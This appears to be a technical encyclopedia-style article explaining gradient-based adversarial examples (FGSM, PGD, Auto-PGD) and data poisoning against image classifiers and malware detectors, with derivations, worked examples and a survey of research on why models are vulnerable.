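# Gradient-Based Adversarial Examples and Data Poisoning

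## Input gradients and the two kinds of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker can slightly change an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and security researchers usually call the attack evasion. An attacker can also change or add training examples before the model is trained, so that the resulting model serves the attacker. This is called data poisoning. If the model is differentiable and its inputs are continuous, both attacks can use derivatives, as ordinary training does, to find the direction in which a small change does the most damage.

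### The loss and its two gradients

A classifier is a function of two things: an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. It produces a raw score for each class (a logit), and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A loss function, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write as J(θ, x, y), turns the scores for input x and correct label y into a single number. The loss is small when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training by gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, moves the parameters a little way against it, and repeats this over many examples:

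θ ← θ − η · ∂J/∂θ

where η is the step size.

Logistic regression, a very simple classifier, is small enough to work through by hand. It has a weight vector w and an offset b, labels of +1 or −1, a score z = w·x + b, and the loss log(1 + exp(−yz)). Let s be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The chain rule then yields two derivatives:

∂J/∂w = −y · s · x

∂J/∂x = −y · s · w

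The attacker uses the input gradient ∂J/∂x, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. Computing it takes nearly all the same arithmetic as computing ∂J/∂w, the gradient used in training. For example, a model with w = (2, −1) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 1) a score of 1, which is right because the correct label is +1. Here s is about 0.27 and the input gradient is (−0.54, 0.27), so lowering the first feature and raising the second increases the loss. If the attacker moves the input to (0.6, 1.4), the score falls to −0.2 and the prediction flips.

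Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a neural network's training gradients, runs the input forward through the network, stores the intermediate values, and then works backward from the loss. At each layer it computes one derivative with respect to the layer's parameters and another with respect to the layer's input. It needs the second to continue to the layer before. The first layer's input is the image itself. Training doesn't use the derivative with respect to the image, but an attacker can get it from the same software, with roughly as much computation as one training step on one example.

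Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, write the result out for a network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input feature i to hidden neuron k, hₖ is that neuron's output, and wₖ is the weight from the neuron to the final output. Each path from the feature to the output contributes to the gradient the product of its weights and the slopes of the neurons it passes through. The factor g(1 − g) at the front causes a problem for the attacker, as discussed later.

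### Measuring a change

An image is a vector of pixel values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An audio clip is a waveform, thousands of samples of air pressure per second, and a sensor reading may be a single temperature or voltage. Nudge any of these numbers and the result is still a valid input, which is what "continuous" means here. (Strictly speaking, files round the numbers. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that.)

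Write the change as δ = x′ − x, where x′ is the altered input. Attackers nearly always measure its size with an ℓp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it becomes ℓ∞, the largest single change. The number of changed coordinates is called ℓ0, although it is not a true norm. Attack research has concentrated on a few of these measures. For instance, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) develops separate attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

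The choice matters more than it may seem. Consider two ways of altering a 28 × 28 greyscale image, which has 784 pixels:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.2 permits the faint wash over the whole image and forbids the single white dot, while an ℓ2 limit of 2 does the opposite. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) reports that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks typically change all the pixels slightly, which resembles blurring, while ℓ1 attacks change a few pixels a lot, which looks like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these norms measures what a person would notice. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) calls the p-norm a "mathematically convenient surrogate" for the true distance, which depends on the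 application.

The harm a perturbation does depends on its direction as well as its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reduced a small network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero by altering the pixels by about 0.06 on average (as a root mean square). When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, the network still classified about half of the digits correctly, even though people could hardly read them. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to line up with the harmful one.

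The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make, and it is meaningful only for a specified norm. The attacker looks for the δ that raises the loss most while ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, usually with an extra condition that keeps every pixel within its valid range. A minimum-norm attack has no budget and looks for the smallest change that causes an error. In their evasion paper, Biggio and colleagues prefer the budget because a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold a little, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to cause a high-confidence error.

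These attacks are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters θ and can therefore compute its gradients. Few real attackers have that much access. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, defend the assumption as a worst case, since a system whose safety depends on a secret may fail badly once the secret is out. A white-box test shows how low a classifier's performance can fall only if it finds the best possible attack. A gradient search that gets stuck before then makes the classifier look safer than it is. An attacker without access to the parameters can train a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in for the target, and compute gradients on that.

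### The two attacks side by side

Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, puts evasion and poisoning into almost the same words. Zhu (2018), in *Machine Teaching and its Applications*, a set of lecture slides, calls them level 1 and level 2. In slightly adapted notation, the level 1 attack on a test item x with correct label y is:

minimize ‖x′ − x‖ₚ over x′, such that the model θ gives x′ a label other than y

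The model θ stays fixed throughout. The level 2 attack is on a training set D:

minimize ‖D′ − D‖ₚ over D′, such that A(D′) has the property Ψ

A is the learning algorithm, which takes a data set and returns a model, and Ψ is whatever the attacker wants to be true of that model. The poisoning is targeted if the attacker wants a wrong prediction on one chosen future input, and indiscriminate if the attacker wants low accuracy overall. The goal can also concern regression. In one of the slides' examples, a line is fitted to a century of records of ice cover on a Wisconsin lake, and the attacker edits the records as little as possible to make the downward trend disappear. The distance between two data sets can also be measured in different ways. In the optimal control paper, Zhu suggests counting the modified items or adding up the Euclidean distances by which their features moved.

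That paper treats both attacks as problems of steering a system. For an adversarial example, the system is trivial because it only adds the attacker's change to the image, while for poisoning it is the training algorithm.

### Why poisoning is harder

Every change to the training data changes the model, so moving a poisoned point further in the same direction can stop helping the attacker. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, y = θx, by least squares to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), which gives a slope of 1. An attacker who wants the slope as low as possible adds a third point at (c, −1), and the refitted slope is (5 − c)/(5 + c²). The slope is 0.67 at c = 1, 0.14 at c = 3, and −0.05 at c = 10. At c = 100 it has risen back to −0.01, because a value of −1 so far from the origin fits an almost flat line. An attacker who alters a test input to a fixed linear model doesn't face this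 reversal, since every further step in the same direction lowers the score by the same amount.

The derivative that the poisoner needs has an additional factor as well. Let L be the attacker's objective, say the learned model's loss on some clean validation data, and let θ̂ be the learned parameters. Then

dL/dc = (∂θ̂/∂c) · (∂L/∂θ̂)

Backpropagation gives ∂L/∂θ̂ in the usual way. The other factor, ∂θ̂/∂c, is the rate at which the learned parameters change as one training point changes, and a single backward pass through the trained model does not compute it. Demontis and colleagues say that poisoning attacks are harder to derive than evasion attacks because the learner's optimization problem is nested inside the attacker's.

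Testing a candidate training set takes more computation than testing a candidate adversarial example, because the attacker has to train a model instead of running one once. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and they had to solve its training problem again after every step of the attack.

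White-box access also has to cover more for a poisoner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) says that full knowledge of a support vector machine means knowing the loss function and the weight on the regularization term, the penalty that keeps the parameters small. For a model trained by gradient descent, it means knowing the starting parameters, the loss and the learning rate. The poisoner would also like to know the rest of the training data, but Biggio, Nelson and Laskov concede that this is generally unrealistic and suggest using a substitute data set from the same source. However, the poisoner doesn't need to alter the test inputs, and adding training data may be easy. Web repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks) often collect malware samples for training, and anyone can send them some.

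### What both attacks assume

Gradient-based attacks need a derivative. The predicted label is constant almost everywhere and then jumps, so attackers differentiate the score or the loss behind it instead. Isolated kinks do little harm, and the 2013 evasion method requires only that the score be differentiable almost everywhere. A decision tree provides no useful derivative. For poisoning, the learned parameters must also vary smoothly with the training data. In a support vector machine, they do so only while the same training points determine the boundary, so Biggio and colleagues kept the steps of their poisoning attack small.

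The derivative must also remain informative over the distance that the attacker moves. A gradient describes the loss at one point, and the attacker relies on the approximation

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∂J/∂x

Demontis and colleagues note that this can hold for sufficiently small changes, and for larger ones if the model is close to linear. It can fail badly elsewhere because the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at g = 0.999. A network that is very sure of its answer therefore has almost no gradient to follow. Biggio and colleagues encountered this problem when they attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Neural networks appeared much more robust than support vector machines, which they traced to flat regions where the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each malicious file toward known legitimate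 ones, the search resumed and the networks missed more of the files, so the apparent robustness was largely due to the search method.

Finally, the attacker must be free to make any small change to the input. This is roughly true of pixels. In the PDF study, the features were keyword counts, which are whole numbers, and the attacker could only increase them because removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file. Text and program code restrict changes even more.

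### Origins

Researchers were attacking learning systems before they used gradients to do it. In the mid-2000s, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), they showed that small edits to a message could get spam past linear filters. Of the gradient attacks described here, poisoning came first. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues added a single optimized point to a training set of 100 handwritten digits and, in the runs they display, raised a support vector machine's error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In 2013 they published an evasion attack in which adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords to malicious PDFs almost always got them past a linear detector. At the end of that year Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks, including one that recognized everyday objects in photographs, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their method solved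 a new optimization problem for every image, which Goodfellow and colleagues replaced a year later with a single gradient step.

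## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest way to attack an input is to rely on the linear approximation over the whole budget. The attacker computes the input gradient g = ∂J/∂x once, pretends that the loss keeps this slope everywhere nearby, and solves

maximize g · δ over δ, such that ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

This problem has an exact answer for every norm, and the answers look quite different from one another.

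### The best step under each limit

An ℓ∞ limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can choose each one on its own. Coordinate i adds gᵢδᵢ to the loss. That product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε, which gives

δ = ε · sign(g)

and raises the linearized loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Only the sign of each gradient coordinate matters. A pixel with almost no influence moves as far as the most influential one, because moving it uses up none of the budget for the others.

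Under an ℓ2 limit, g · δ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best change points straight along the gradient: δ = εg/‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it, so all of it goes to the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ|. (In an image that pixel soon reaches black or white, and the attacker moves on to the next largest.)

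In each case the gain is ε‖g‖_q, where the q-norm is the dual of the p-norm that limits the change, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. By Hölder's inequality, g · δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, so no other change within the budget increases the linearized loss more.

The two-feature classifier from the previous section, with w = (2, −1) and a score of 1 at x = (1, 1), shows the difference. With ε = 0.4:

| Limit | Best δ | Gain in linearized loss | New score |
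|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.4, +0.4) | ε‖g‖₁ | −0.2 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.36, +0.18) | ε‖g‖₂ | 0.11 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.4, 0) | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.2 |

Only the ℓ∞ step flips the prediction, because an ℓ∞ limit allows more change than the other two for the same ε, not because the method is better.

For logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. The loss depends on the input only through y(w · x + b) and always rises when that quantity falls. Since the quantity is linear in x, the attacker has nothing to approximate. The worst change is δ = −εy · sign(w), and the worst-case loss is

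log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

Clipping the altered pixels to their valid range doesn't change this, because each pixel still moves as far as it can in the direction that raises the loss. However, the gradient gives only a linear estimate of the increase. In the example, the estimate is 0.32, but the loss rises by 0.48 because the logistic loss curves upward.

### Many small changes add up

Consider a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, and a linear score whose weights are all 0.01 or −0.01. Let ε be 8/255, or eight brightness steps of an 8-bit image. The sign step shifts the score by

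3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the attacker changes every pixel by the same amount but picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is then

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The ratio between the two is √3,072, or about 55. The two noise patterns would look equally faint to a person, but one moves the score about 55 times as far.

Goodfellow and colleagues based a general explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. Designers keep neural networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. For instance, the common ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a step that is optimal for a linear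 model to hurt deep networks too.

### What the method achieved in 2014

Their experiments bore this out. On the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, the sign step raised it to 99%. The other results come from tasks with ten classes:

| Model | Data and ε | Error on adversarial inputs | Average confidence |
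|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST digits, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST digits, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is one whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The budgets are large. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with a budget such as 8/255. The method can also work with a much smaller ε. A demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, used 0.007, which matched the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

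The step requires only one extra gradient computation, so it also made training on adversarial examples practical. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its perturbed version, and generated new perturbations as the network changed. The maxout network's error on adversarial inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence on the inputs it still misclassified was 81.4%. In control runs, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error stayed at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, because random noise seldom points in the harmful direction.

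The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same single-step attack that the network had trained on. It is therefore a lower bound on the worst error an attack with the same budget could cause, and attacks that take several steps can often cause more.

### When one step overshoots

The linear approximation leaves out a second-order term. If the loss is smooth, then

J(x + δ) = J(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

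where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, at some point between x and x + δ. Suppose that the curvature in any direction is at most L in size. The error of the approximation is then at most ½L‖δ‖₂². A full sign step has ‖δ‖₂² = nε², so its predicted gain is ε‖g‖₁ and its error is at most ½Lnε². The gain grows in proportion to ε and the error bound with its square. The step is certain to raise the loss if ε is below 2‖g‖₁/(Ln). Beyond that it may still work, but the gradient no longer guarantees it.

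The step raises the loss more than the linear approximation predicts when the loss curves upward, as in logistic regression, but it can overshoot when the loss curves downward. Suppose the downward curvature along the sign direction is a constant c. A step of size t then raises the loss by t‖g‖₁ − ½ct², which peaks at t = ‖g‖₁/c and falls back to zero at twice that size. With ‖g‖₁ = 30 and c = 1,500, the best step is 0.02, which raises the loss by 0.30. The full budget of 8/255 raises it by only 0.20, and any step beyond 0.04 lowers it. An attacker who always takes the full step could therefore report that the model withstood the attack even though a smaller perturbation would fool it.

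A ReLU network needs a different analysis because its score is exactly linear within a region around x and changes slope abruptly at the region's border, instead of curving smoothly. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove a condition under which one step is sure to succeed. For a two-class score f, the nearest point where the linear piece reaches zero is |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ away. A step slightly past that point produces an adversarial example if it stays inside the region and doesn't reach an input whose true label is different. A small score, a steep gradient and a large linear region therefore all help the attacker. They also prove that if the score never changes by more than C per unit of distance, an input that the model classifies correctly with a score of size s has no adversarial example closer than s/C.

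Curvature in smooth networks comes from the activation function σ, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted input. For one hidden layer with input weights vₖ and output weights aₖ, the second-order term of the score is

½ Σₖ aₖ σ″(zₖ)(vₖ · δ)²

where zₖ is the weighted input of unit k. A network with a small σ″ stays close to linear for longer. If near-linearity is what makes networks vulnerable, a larger σ″ might be expected to protect them.

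In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the maximum of |σ″| from below 1 to 50 in networks trained on adversarial examples. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks much stronger than a single gradient step. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose until the maximum was between 4 and 10, then declined. Their best activation reached 54.8%, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 51.7% for GELU, a popular smooth alternative whose maximum they list as 0.8.

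The rise at the low end fits the linear explanation, but a simpler possibility is that nearly linear activations produce weaker models. In a separate set of normally trained networks, accuracy on clean images also dropped when the maximum was below about 4. Yu and colleagues link the decline to a sharper loss surface, but they measure sharpness with respect to the parameters, so their experiments don't show how reliable a gradient step on the input is. They also trained each setting only once, so the evidence for differences of about three percentage points is weak.

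### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues followed a maxout network's scores along the sign direction as ε increased. The scores ran along a few straight segments, and once a wrong answer appeared, it held over a wide range of ε. This contradicts the suggestion, made before 2014, that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, and that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks creates them. Averaging several networks did not remove the errors either. When they attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks as a whole, its error was 91.1%. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored point, still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

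Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument from dimension ignores the growth of the clean score w · x. If weights and pixels keep the same distribution, this score also grows in proportion to n, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to it. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over fifty times as many, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both had a test error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required perturbations with ℓ2 lengths of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier easier to fool.

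The two sides assume different things about the clean score. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so the clean score grows as fast as the attack's effect on it. If the signs of the weights have little to do with the image, the clean score grows only like √n and the attack's effect overtakes it. High dimension therefore makes a model vulnerable only when the clean score is small relative to the size of the weights.

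Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. Following its gradient turns the black half grey and then white, which changes the image's true class. Their conclusion that linear behaviour is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples seems hard to dispute, although the example is, as they admit, very artificial.

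They propose boundary tilting instead. Images hardly vary along many directions in the input space, so a classifier can tilt its boundary toward one of these directions with little effect on how it classifies them. Suppose that all the data lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The weights (1, 0) separate the two points and leave each at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The weights (0.1, 1) separate them just as well, but leave each only about 0.1 from the boundary. The shortest path across the boundary then runs almost entirely along the second coordinate, which doesn't vary in the data.

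On the 3s and 7s, regularization controlled the tilt. Tanay and Griffin measured the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 and the average 7. It was about 4 degrees with strong regularization and about 83 degrees with weak regularization. The weakly regularized classifiers overfitted, as their training error approached zero while their test error rose. The better regularized classifiers had adversarial perturbations that resembled a blurred 3 minus a blurred 7, while those of the weakly regularized classifiers were faint and noisy, like the ones that fool deep networks. From this likeness, Tanay and Griffin conjecture that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear kind of tilting caused by overfitting, but they did not test this on deep networks. One of their own results also fits this conjecture poorly. When they rescaled each pixel before training,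 the boundary tilted to about 86 degrees but the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, so the low-variance directions evidently contained something useful.

### Fragile features and random networks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar explanation. It attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that really do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. For labels y of +1 or −1, *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) describes such a feature f as one where y · f(x) is positive on average on normal data, and lower on average once the attacker has perturbed x. Standard training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people can't see.

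In their main experiment, they perturbed each training image toward a wrong class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. Every label in this data set looks wrong to a person. In a blog post also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they report that the new classifier reached 44% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. The labels can follow a fixed rule, with every dog labelled as a cat and every cat as a bird. A classifier that learned the visible shapes from such data would call dogs cats and score badly, so the new classifier's accuracy must come from the perturbations.

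This result counts against overfitting as the main cause, because a direction that merely fitted accidents of one training set would not help another classifier with new images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who began as sceptics replicated and extended the finding in a published exchange. However, it doesn't apply to every adversarial example. Other researchers have constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a second classifier learns nothing about normal images from them.

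Theorems about untrained networks show that adversarial examples don't require learned features. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved that for most ReLU networks with random weights and layers of decreasing width, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation of length on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the input dimension, and that gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough in networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the existence result to deeper networks of constant depth and shows that the adversarial examples arise because these networks compute functions that are very close to linear, with a deviation that shrinks as the layers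 get wider.

A random linear classifier would have its decision boundary at a distance of ‖x‖/√d from the input. Its weights are unrelated to the input, so the clean score is small and the boundary is near. This is the case where Goodfellow's argument from dimension works. For a 3,072-input image with a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.5, ‖x‖ is about 28 and the predicted distance is about 0.5, up to a constant factor, while a full sign step of 8/255 has length 1.7.

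These proofs show that adversarial examples don't require overfitting or fragile features, since an untrained network has neither. But they can't explain the 44%, because a perturbation computed from random weights contains no information about dogs or cats. The evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which near-linearity in many dimensions allows a small change to the input to alter the output, and the data largely determine which small changes work in a trained network.

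### Interference inside the network

A newer explanation for adversarial examples concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Natural inputs activate few features at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features a little so that the interference adds up.

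Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks that squeeze many classes through a narrow layer. They derived the best ℓ2 perturbation from the geometry of the class directions and compared it with the one an iterated gradient attack found. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. In a linear network, though, the best ℓ2 perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so any competent gradient attack should find it. The paper's explanation of why that gradient has components in seemingly unrelated features is more interesting. Stevinson and colleagues regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and as a complement to older explanations.

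Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider whether superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy models to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the models packed in more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from one dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Training on adversarial examples reduced both superposition and vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and showed only that more robust versions were easier to decompose into separate features, an indirect sign of less superposition.

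Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this work to fragile features. In a similar toy model, 30 of the 100 features had an amplitude of 6 and the other 70 an amplitude of 0.2. After training on adversarial examples, the model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while a normally trained model kept all 100 at two of those levels. The setup partly determined this result, because the attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, several times the size of a weak feature, so no model could have relied on those features under attack. The toy model also differs from photographs, where nobody knows in advance which features are fragile.

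## Repeated gradient steps within a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it to step all the way to the edge of the budget. An attacker with more computation can take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and repeat. The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), although the attacker increases the loss instead of decreasing it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to test classifiers and to train more robust ones.

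### The algorithm

Take an image x with correct label y, an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set, by adding to each pixel of x a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g at the current point.
3. Add α · sign(g).
4. Project: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit.
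5. Clip every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows g/‖g‖₂, and projection shrinks a change δ that has become too long to εδ/‖δ‖₂.

Suppose that a pixel has the value 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, seven steps might go like this:

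| Step | Sign of gradient | After the signed step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | − | 104 | 104 |
| 7 | + | 106 | 106 |

The pixel is at 108 before both step 4 and step 5, but its gradient changes sign between them because it depends on all the other pixels, and the rest of the image has changed in the meantime. The fast gradient sign method would have put this pixel at 108 and left it there. Clipping to the 0–255 range matters only near black or white. A pixel that starts at 250 could reach 258 under the budget, but has to stop at 255.

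### Step size, steps and restarts

A signed step moves a pixel by α however small its gradient is, so PGD with a fixed α keeps jumping back and forth across a peak of the loss. A smaller α makes the jumps smaller but also reduces how far a given number of steps can move a pixel. After a random start, a pixel may have to move 2ε to reach the opposite limit, so α times the number of steps should be at least 2ε.

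Common settings don't always satisfy this. To train their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, which covers 14 of the 16 units. On MNIST they used steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so 40 steps cover only 0.4 of a possible 0.6. More steps and more random starts both lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network:

| Steps | Random starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
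|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

With restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails to fool the network.

Returns from extra steps diminish quickly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.96% after one step, 49.12% after 20 and 47.51% after 100. AutoAttack, the set of attacks described below, lowered it further, to 44.28%. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, reported in Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Croce and Hein (2020) conclude in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free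 Attacks* that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

Their alternative, Auto-PGD, chooses the step size as it goes. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to carry a pixel across the whole allowed range, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

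- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not halved there.

After Auto-PGD halves the step size, it resumes from the best point it has found. The early steps explore the allowed set, and the later ones refine the best candidate. Auto-PGD also uses momentum to reduce zigzagging. Each move is three quarters of the new projected step plus one quarter of the previous move, and Auto-PGD projects the result again. The user chooses only the number of steps.

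### Many peaks of similar height

A neural network's loss can have many local peaks within the budget, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. If there were only one peak, carefully chosen gradient steps would find the worst perturbation from any starting point. Finding the highest of many peaks is a non-convex problem, and in general no efficient method is guaranteed to solve such problems.

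Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers, both for normally trained networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

The runs found more than one peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. On the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step could not have found them.

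From this they conjectured that no attack using only loss gradients will find much better maxima than PGD does, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein list a PGD result of 47.04% for the public version, which AutoAttack lowered to 44.04%. The conjecture failed badly for some later defences, with drops of more than 30 percentage points. Agreement between random starts shows only that PGD reaches the same loss each time. If the gradients are uninformative, every start can fail in the same way.

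### Which loss to climb

The usual choice is cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training. With logits z and class probabilities p, the cross-entropy and its input gradient are

CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∂CE/∂x = (p_y − 1) · ∂z_y/∂x + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ · ∂zᵢ/∂x

When the network gives the correct answer a probability p_y close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term in the gradient. A signed step works as well with a gradient of 10⁻²⁰ as with a gradient of 1, but it fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

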